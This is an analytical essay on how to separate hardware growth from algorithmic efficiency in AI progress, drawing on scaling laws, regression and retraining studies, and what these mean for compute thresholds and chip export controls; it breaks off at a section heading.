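# Telling Hardware from Algorithms in AI Progress: What Outside Monitors Can Measure

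## What effective compute means and why governments want it split

Effective compute measures what goes into training an AI system. It is the amount of computation a developer used multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods used it. Both factors have grown quickly for more than a decade, and AI systems have improved with them. Governments have a practical reason to measure the two separately, because the policies they tried first, such as limits on chip exports, apply to hardware but not to methods.

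A system like ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running an example through the network, measuring how far the output is from the right answer, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic, so researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation.

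Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, one small piece at a time. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant or agent, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The standard measure for the first stage is pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

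Loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, and researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite the early finding by Kaplan, McCandlish and others that the loss of language models follows a power law in compute over several orders of magnitude. In its simplest form the law reads

L = a · C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, and the next factor of ten would cut it by 11% again. Steady progress therefore takes exponentially growing compute, unless somebody finds a better method.

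### Counting the operations

Physical compute is the number of operations a training run performs, whatever the quality of the software. It is the product of the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilization), and the run's duration.

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, and its methods page, *Estimation*, shows how to estimate training compute from chip time. For example, OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work that one V100 chip would do in 2,500 days. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second in the number format that Epoch assumes OpenAI used. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak speed, and at an assumed 30% the total comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations directly when a developer has published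 the model's design. For a standard language model, the count is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text processed.

Many developers publish neither. Epoch grades its estimates by confidence. The best grade means an estimate is within a factor of 3 either way, and the worst, which includes the estimate for GPT-4, means within a factor of 31. So even the supposedly easy half of the problem can be uncertain by more than a year's progress.

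The four factors grow at different rates. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and speed per chip 1.41×. Utilization rose about 1.1× a year, though that estimate rests on only 22 models. Training time has supplied about a third of the growth in compute, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027.

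### Efficiency as a sideways shift

Algorithmic efficiency is how many times less physical compute a newer method needs than an older one to reach the same capability. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in the February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, explains it with a chart that has training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. More compute moves a developer to the right along the curve. A better method moves the whole curve to the left, so that every level of capability becomes cheaper by the same factor. Call that factor A. The scaling law for the new method is then

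L = a · (A · C)⁻ᵇ

and the product A · C is the effective compute. A developer who spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a method three times as efficient gets the model that the old method would have produced with 3 × 10²⁵.

Hernandez and Brown made one of the first such measurements. They measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute. To calculate the growth in effective compute between 2012 and 2018, they multiplied the 25× efficiency gain over that period by the 300,000× growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which gives 7.5 million. The two gains multiply because researchers used more operations and each operation did more.

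They also showed how much the result depends on the choice of reference. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the 44× gain would have been 30×. They saw a larger problem in that the method measures only reductions in the compute needed for existing capabilities. AlexNet did something no earlier system could do, and nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown suspected that gains of this kind might be worth a factor of 100 or more. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists the same weakness in the concept of effective compute and adds that some improvements are worth more at larger scale, but keeps the concept as a useful abstraction. That seems right, as long as the number is treated as a rough estimate.

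Some gains could be assigned to either factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, gives the example of a developer that runs its chips at 60% utilization and then buys more of them. The larger cluster is harder to keep busy, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers rewrite the low-level code and bring it back to 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5× software gain, but an outsider sees only more compute at the same utilization. Multiplying the company's software figure by the outsider's compute figure therefore counts the same gain twice. The post suggests that something like this may inflate Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that efficiency improves about 4× a year. If physical compute means operations actually performed, the recovered utilization counts as physical compute.

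Better training text lets a model reach the same capability with fewer operations, so it normally counts towards algorithmic efficiency, and Ho thinks it may account for most of the measured gains. Some of that text now comes from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a thirtyfold efficiency gain if one ignores the teacher's compute but no gain if one includes it, and there is no agreed rule on which to do.

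### The growth identity

Over any period, the definitions give

growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose physical compute grows 4× a year and efficiency grows 3×. Effective compute then grows 12× a year. We can split this growth between the two by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Log 4 is 56% of log 12, so physical compute accounts for 56% of the growth and efficiency for 44%.

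Now suppose software progress doubles in speed, so the developer gets two years' worth of efficiency gains in one year. Efficiency grows 3 × 3 = 9×, and effective compute grows 4 × 9 = 36×. Effective compute would also grow 36× if efficiency growth stayed at 3× and the developer tripled its growth in compute, from 4× to 12×.

| Case | Physical compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Share of growth from compute |
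|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4× | 3× | 12× | 56% |
| Software speeds up | 4× | 9× | 36× | 39% |
| Hardware speeds up | 12× | 3× | 36× | 69% |

An observer who sees only how good the models are cannot tell the second row from the third, because A and C enter the formula for the loss only as a product, and any number of pairs of values fit the same curve. To attribute progress to hardware or algorithms, the observer has to measure at least one of A and C separately.

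### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year.

Chip performance per dollar has grown more slowly, by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's detailed analysis gives a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66% and covers sales from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by nearly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and performance on real workloads can differ considerably.

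As a rough check, 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute, although the series may not cover the same years. On those numbers, about three quarters of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper computation.

A six-year trend line can hide a change in the latest year. In September 2025 Epoch AI observed that growth in training compute had slowed. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch expected growth to return to trend, though perhaps not for long. Five months later, Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason. The supply of chips kept expanding. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since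 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Developers' budgets have grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported on 18 November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×.

No comparable figure exists for efficiency. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year, and some estimates fall outside it.

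### What governments would do with the split

Export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips. Compute thresholds attach legal duties to any model whose training used more than a set number of operations; the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that lawmakers chose compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Both policies apply to physical compute rather than algorithmic efficiency, although a developer short of chips also has fewer for experiments that could improve its algorithms.

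A fixed compute threshold covers less as algorithmic efficiency rises. Take a capability that needs exactly 10²⁵ FLOP today. If efficiency grows 3× a year, a developer can reach it in three years with 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and a regulator who wants to keep catching it must lower the threshold 27-fold. If efficiency grows 9× a year, the developer needs only 1.4 × 10²² FLOP and the threshold must drop 729-fold. *The Closing Window* points out that a lower threshold is also hard to enforce, because training at such scales fits on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, it adds, control through compute would probably become infeasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that treaty inspectors would likewise have to watch a growing share of the world's chips,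 or a large share from the start.

Growth in physical compute causes the opposite problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, enough to strain the offices that must supervise them. Compute growth is a reason to raise the threshold and efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, so a regulator needs to know both rates to set it sensibly.

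Critics doubt that training compute deserves this much weight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) collects their arguments: a developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time per question, distil a large model into one below the threshold, or fine-tune an existing model using less than 1% of its pretraining compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) objects that nearly every major regulation in force or in draft was based on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs drive progress. If they are right, the case for attribution gets stronger, because a government would need to know when that assumption no longer held.

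The most urgent reason concerns AI systems that do AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. An AI system that improves training methods helps to produce a better system, which a company can put to work on the next improvement almost at once. Hardware can't feed back this quickly, because new chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction. A gigawatt-scale data centre alone takes about two years to build, according to Epoch. A hardware boom also shows up in chip sales and building sites, whereas software-led acceleration could happen inside one company on the chips it already has.

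Whether the loop would speed up or fade depends partly on what economists call the returns to research effort, r. It is defined so that doubling all the research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

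Those estimates depend on attribution too. Ho notes that earlier ones assumed efficiency gains of 3× a year, while his own best guess is 10×, which would raise r. But some of the gains credited to research may come from a few old ideas that became more effective as training runs grew, which would lower r. He now thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

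Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from AI companies. These would cover the pace of efficiency gains, which could signal that such an explosion has begun, and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The limited data they have suggest that software progress alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. In that case, chip controls would still slow software progress. They call the evidence on this mixed, and the companies hold most of the information that could settle it.

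## A statistical split of ten years of published language models

AI companies hold the best records of how efficient their methods are, so the first attempts to separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress used published papers. A paper on a new language model usually gives the model's date, its size, how much text it was trained on and its score on a standard test. With enough papers, researchers can use statistics to estimate how much better newer models perform than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text, and attribute the difference to algorithms.

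Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used this approach on image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet comparison had relied on a single target accuracy. The harder the target, the more important algorithms appear, because early designs could reach an easy target with a little more compute but might never reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the choice of target could change the measured rate of algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten. To avoid this problem, they fitted one equation to models of every accuracy. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, and that algorithms and compute had contributed about equally to progress.

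Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then did the same for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 3× a year.

### The data and the equation

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers published between 2012 and 2023, and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models had all the information the researchers needed. Each had a score on at least one of three standard texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. The score, called perplexity, is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other.

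Their starting point is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law. It splits compute into the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + P / Nᵅ + Q / Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the size of the training dataset. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model is, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. P, Q, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate.

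To add algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with time:

effective N = N · e^(g·t)

effective D = D · e^(h·t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which methods get better at using parameters and data. A model built at time t then performs like a larger model, with more data, built at the reference date. Physical compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute is physical compute multiplied by e^((g+h)·t). That last factor is algorithmic efficiency, and it doubles every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

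In the preferred fit, g is about 0.06 and h about 0.9, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year. Nearly all of the gain appears as better use of data, but the equation cannot separate better algorithms from better text. It does not measure algorithms directly, and efficiency is any improvement associated with a later date after accounting for N and D.

### The estimate and its revision

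Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared them by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the abstract, they rounded these figures to 8 months and 5 to 14 months.

They later rechecked the data, corrected some errors, and changed how they pooled the different versions of their statistical model so that the result better reflected the disagreement between them. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference, still gives a halving time of 8 months in its abstract, but with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The table compares the two versions of the paper at the 95% confidence level, with halving times converted into yearly gains.

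| Version | Halving time, months | 95% interval, months | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Preprint, ten best equations | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Revised, preferred equation | 6.1 | 2.4 to 14.8 | 3.9× (1.8× to 32×) |
| Revised, all equations | 7.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 | 3.0× (1.4× to 10,000×) |

Ho and colleagues doubt the fastest values, and a gain of 10,000× a year is absurd. The central estimates moved little, but the slow end of the range is much better established than the fast end, and most of the uncertainty lies above 3×.

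Recent publications still use the narrower interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments, cites a 2024 study for gains of 2 to 6× a year, which matches the preprint's interval and not the revised one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses 8.4 months with the original interval. The difference matters for compute thresholds. Suppose again that a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today. At 2 to 6× a year, a developer could reach it in three years with between 5 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that a regulator can plan around. At the 1.5 to 64× a year that the revised abstract implies, the range runs from 4 × 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too wide to plan around.

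### Dividing the gains between compute and algorithms

The simplest way to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms is to extrapolate the trend. Ho and colleagues calculated that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved performance as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Together these increased effective compute 22 billion-fold, and physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. They warn against taking the 22,000 figure literally, since no comparison in their data shows an efficiency gain of even 10,000×.

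They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who earned it. The method is useful here because the credit each factor gets can depend on which one is counted first. Suppose more compute would halve a model's perplexity and better algorithms would cut it by a fifth, so that together they take it from 100 to 40. If we add the compute first, it gets credit for 50 points and the algorithms for 10. If we add the algorithms first, they get 20 points and compute gets 40. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, which here gives compute 45 points and algorithms 15, a split of 75% to 25%.

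Ho and colleagues did this for pairs of well-known models. These are some of the revised results, in which rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100%:

| From | To | Larger models and datasets | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 76% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 (2021) | 90% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 (2021) | 93% | 7% |

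Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, an improved type, read text one piece at a time. The transformer replaced them and underlies today's language models. Across all pairs, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the gains to scale and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

Algorithms account for a smaller share of progress in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think the likelier reason is that spending on compute took off around 2018, rather than that algorithmic progress slowed. The same rate of algorithmic progress would then be a smaller part of a larger total. The split also depends heavily on which two models are compared. Hardware's share is 57% in one comparison and 93% in another, and the revised paper calls these figures illustrative.

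### Compute and date rise together

A regression can separate the effects of two causes only where one varies without the other. Separating the effect of compute from that of date would be easier with some old designs trained with very large amounts of compute and some new designs trained with very little. Small recent models exist, but nobody in 2014 trained a recurrent network with 10²² FLOP.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every developer's compute grows 4× a year and loss falls 11% a year. How much of the fall is due to compute depends on b, the exponent in the simple scaling law, which measures how strongly loss responds to compute. If b is 0.05, compute growth explains about 60% of the fall, and efficiency must have grown 2.6× a year to explain the rest. If b is 0.07, efficiency needs to have grown only 1.3× a year, and if b is 0.03, it must have grown 12×. All three answers fit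 the data perfectly, because in this example models with the same date all have the same compute.

The real data are not this bad, since models from the same year vary a lot in size. But the same trouble shows up in several places:

- An equation with no algorithmic progress at all predicts left-out models with an error only about 30% larger than that of the preferred equation.
- Neither time trend, for parameters or for data, differs significantly from zero. Only the combined rate does, because the fit can raise one trend and lower the other with almost no loss of accuracy.
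- When Ho and colleagues left out the transformers, the central estimate hardly moved, but the interval became so wide that it included algorithms getting worse.
- In one revised variant, they counted repeated passes through the same text as extra data, and assumed a single pass where a paper gave no number. The significant progress disappeared. They suspect that the assumption about missing numbers was at fault.

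Epoch AI, where Ho and several co-authors worked, acknowledged in its summary of the study that the two causes are hard to separate because they occurred at the same time. The same problem affects regressions on newer data, including one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that gave 20× a year. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that efficiency gains grow with compute. If so, the equation's time term includes some gains that came from larger training runs.

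### One trend for every developer

The equation assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year, or either having better ones than a university.

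Such differences would cause little bias if they were unrelated to compute. But developers usually decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If developers with better methods also train larger models, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. However, a developer with much better methods may beat its rivals with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one. The regression then underestimates the effect of compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

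Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. With a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% when models built with better methods were trained on more data, and 93% when they were trained on less. These results depend on how much he assumed developers differ, and he cautions against taking the exact numbers seriously.

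Developers seem to differ a great deal in efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a similar regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, but gave each major developer its own level of efficiency. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within one company, some models were about 40 times as efficient as others.

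This also changes the estimate of shared progress. Across all 809 models, the compute needed for a given score fell 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5× a year. For the 122 models from major developers alone, the coefficients imply only a 2.2-fold fall, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress. Developers of smaller models appeared to be more efficient, which would mean that the more common of Whitfill's two cases is the one in which the usual estimates are too high, but that relationship was not statistically significant either.

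### Could the true rate be nine times slower?

Whitfill questions Ho and colleagues' estimate of the exponent β, which describes how strongly loss responds to more data. Their regression gives 0.04, while experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The regression calculates the rate of progress by dividing a time trend by β, so if its estimate of β is nine times too small, its estimate of progress is nine times too fast. The true halving time would then be about six years rather than eight months, and efficiency would grow by about 1.1× a year. Ho later called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

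Whitfill offers the figure as a first pass, and it doesn't hold up when we apply his own formulas. The time trend is part of the same fit, so correcting the exponent changes the trend as well. Whatever the exponent, the equation still has to reproduce the fall in loss that actually happened. In Whitfill's simplified version, which considers only data, the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss is

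β × (growth in data + growth in data efficiency)

with both growth rates on a logarithmic scale. In Ho and colleagues' fit, data efficiency grows by 0.9 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training datasets have grown 2.5× a year, which is also about 0.9. The sum is 1.8, and multiplying by 0.04 gives a fall of 0.07.

If β is raised to 0.37, the sum must shrink to 0.2 to produce the same fall. But growth in data already contributes 0.9, so growth in efficiency would have to be −0.7. Researchers' methods would then have become half as efficient every year, which is not believable. Datasets in the study may have grown more slowly than 2.5× a year, but the same contradiction appears at any growth above about 12% a year. So selection cannot explain the whole gap between the two exponents.

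Differences in method and limits in the data probably explain part of the gap. The experimental exponent describes only the loss above the irreducible level E, whereas Ho and colleagues set E to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it. They also note that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike.

But the same arithmetic shows that the estimate is fragile. If β were 0.08, twice the fitted value and a little above its confidence interval, growth in data would explain the entire fall in loss, with none left to attribute to data efficiency. A much smaller bias than Whitfill suggested would eliminate most of the measured progress.

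Other kinds of evidence are the main reason to reject that possibility. Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers and measured a large gain directly. For language models, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about the same training compute and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. He calculates a gain of 2 to 5× a year from this pair. One pair proves little about the whole field, but the comparison doesn't depend on a regression to separate compute from date.

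### Why Epoch AI's later guess is higher

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed the published estimates, including his own. For progress mainly in pretraining, he lists 3× a year from the 2024 study, 3× from a later regression by Whitfill and two others, 6× from a benchmark-based study that Ho co-wrote, and a median of 16× from Aaron Scher. The error bars run from about 1.1× to 300×.

Some of these studies track how the compute needed to reach a fixed score changes over time, instead of using regression. This needs fewer assumptions, but there are often only a handful of models at each score, which can make the estimates unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A trend line through those two models alone implies that efficiency grows 244 million-fold a year.

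Ho puts an 80% range of 2× to 50× around his best guess of 10× a year. His guess is higher than 3× mainly because it covers all of training, while the 2024 study covered only pretraining. Post-training has become a large source of progress since then. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. He also lists Anthropic's informal figure of 3× a year for post-training. If pretraining and post-training each improved 3× a year and the gains multiplied, the total would be 9× a year. But Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure, and developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a trend.

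The 10× figure is a judgement, not the result of a newer regression. Ho says it might change "depending on the day and what I had for breakfast that morning". He thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, but the increase from 3× to 10× isn't evidence of that, because the two figures measure different things.

### What a government could safely conclude

The safest conclusion is that a fixed compute threshold loses coverage within a few years. Even at the slow end of the revised estimate, the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every two years, and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b suggests a faster rate. That is a good reason to review thresholds regularly, but it doesn't justify a law that lowers them automatically by, say, a factor of three each year.

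A government could also conclude, with less confidence, that growth in compute improved the best models more than algorithms did during this period. Mertens and colleagues reach the same view with newer data, attributing 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. This supports the idea that limits on chips can slow progress at the frontier. But among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the same few years, so chip limits do much less to keep existing capabilities from spreading.

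The regression cannot show whether algorithmic progress is speeding up now, because it assumes a constant rate. Ho and colleagues did test for a single change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. They describe the method as statistically underpowered, so it could easily miss a smaller real change. The regression also needs every model's parameter count and dataset size, which leading developers now often keep secret. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on one website's estimates for many of the large proprietary models, although their main results held without them.

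Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use to answer a question. Across their full sample, all of the shared progress came before mid-2024, with none between then and early 2025. This makes algorithmic progress appear to have stopped during the months when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1.

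## Retraining old and new model designs side by side

Experiments avoid the regression's main problem because the researchers choose both the method and the amount of compute. They can rebuild an old design, train it and a new one on the same text at several compute budgets, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. However, academic groups can afford to train only very small models and have to extrapolate their results to large ones.

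Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments of this kind to find out which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated by regression. They released their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in November 2025 and have since revised it.

### Most single improvements save little compute

The researchers started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, retrained the model, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

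| Newer component | Older component | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse-square-root schedule | under 1.05× |

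Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, the optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters, and position encoding marks the order of the words. Researchers wrote papers about each of these changes, but none of them cuts training compute by as much as half.

The efficiency gains from individual changes also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since the first Transformers predicts a total of 3.55×, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the modern version was only 1.33× as efficient as the old one. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern model than it did among the parts it was designed for. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7×, which is still below the prediction.

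Some changes are hard to test in tiny models, so the team took estimates from other studies: about 3× for better datasets, 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into pieces, and 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Multiplied by the 7.9× gap between a modern Transformer and an LSTM at this scale, these give a total of about 76×, and Ho and colleagues' figure is 290 times larger.

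### Two improvements that grow with compute

The MIT team attributes most of the missing factor to two changes that save more compute the more a developer uses. These scale-dependent improvements make the line steeper on a chart of capability against compute, instead of only shifting it sideways.

The larger of the two was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM keeps a fixed-size memory as it reads, so anything it will need later has to fit into that memory. A Transformer uses attention, which compares each piece of text directly with all the earlier ones. It can also process a whole passage at once during training. The comparisons take a lot of computation, and a very small model gains less from them for the computation they use.

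To measure the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design they fitted a scaling law

L = 1.9 + a · C⁻ᵇ

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent b came out at 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer in the early style and 0.093 for a modern one. Switching to the Transformer changed the slope a good deal, and everything that came afterwards hardly changed it.

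Given these exponents, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute, therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in C. The advantage is 7.9× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and, on the fitted curves, about 29× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

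The other change was in how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed with their Chinchilla law that this gives large models too little data. For the same increase in compute, their formula makes the model 2.8 times larger and the dataset 3.5 times larger.

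Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to calculate how much compute the mistake wasted, and trained no models for this part. By their formula, correcting it saves only 1.2× for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7× for 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× for 10²⁴. That may explain why the error went uncorrected for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it took a series of expensive runs.

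The table gives the resulting breakdown for a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. This budget lies on the long-run trend for notable models, but the largest training runs that year used far more compute.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
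| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. In the first version of the study, they accounted for 91% at a 2025 budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, according to an online summary by MIT FutureTech, the team's lab. That share has been stable across revisions, but the total was 6,930× for the period up to 2023 in the version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presented at the ICML conference in 2026, about twice the current figure. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times the current total. The team thinks the gap could come from data selection, errors in the exponents or many small innovations that it did not test.

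### Why the split has no single answer

The order in which we count an improvement and the extra compute matters only when the improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that the factor it saves changes with the compute budget.

Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An LSTM would need 29 times as much compute as the Transformer, or 8.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, to match its performance. Effective compute, measured against the LSTM, has therefore grown 870-fold.

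| Order | First step | Second step | Algorithms' share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design changes first | New design: 7.9× | Larger budget: 110× | 31% | 69% |
| Budget changes first | Larger budget: 30× | New design: 29× | 50% | 50% |

The budget grows 30-fold in both cases. When it grows after the switch to the Transformer, it also raises the Transformer's advantage from 7.9× to 29×. This extra factor of 3.7 requires both the larger budget and the new design, but it counts as a gain from compute. When the budget grows before the switch, the same factor counts as a gain from the new design.

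Better data would not show which calculation is right, because both use the same measurements. Averaging them, as the Shapley method does, attributes 40% to algorithms, but that is a convention for sharing credit. In the first version of the experiments, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3× and 26×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes these values. They imply a 780-fold gain, of which algorithms account for 28% or 49%, depending on the calculation.

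A government that asks what share of progress comes from algorithms therefore needs to say whether it means the gain from a new method at last year's budget or at this year's. Both are well defined, and a developer could measure both.

### Which improvements depend on scale?

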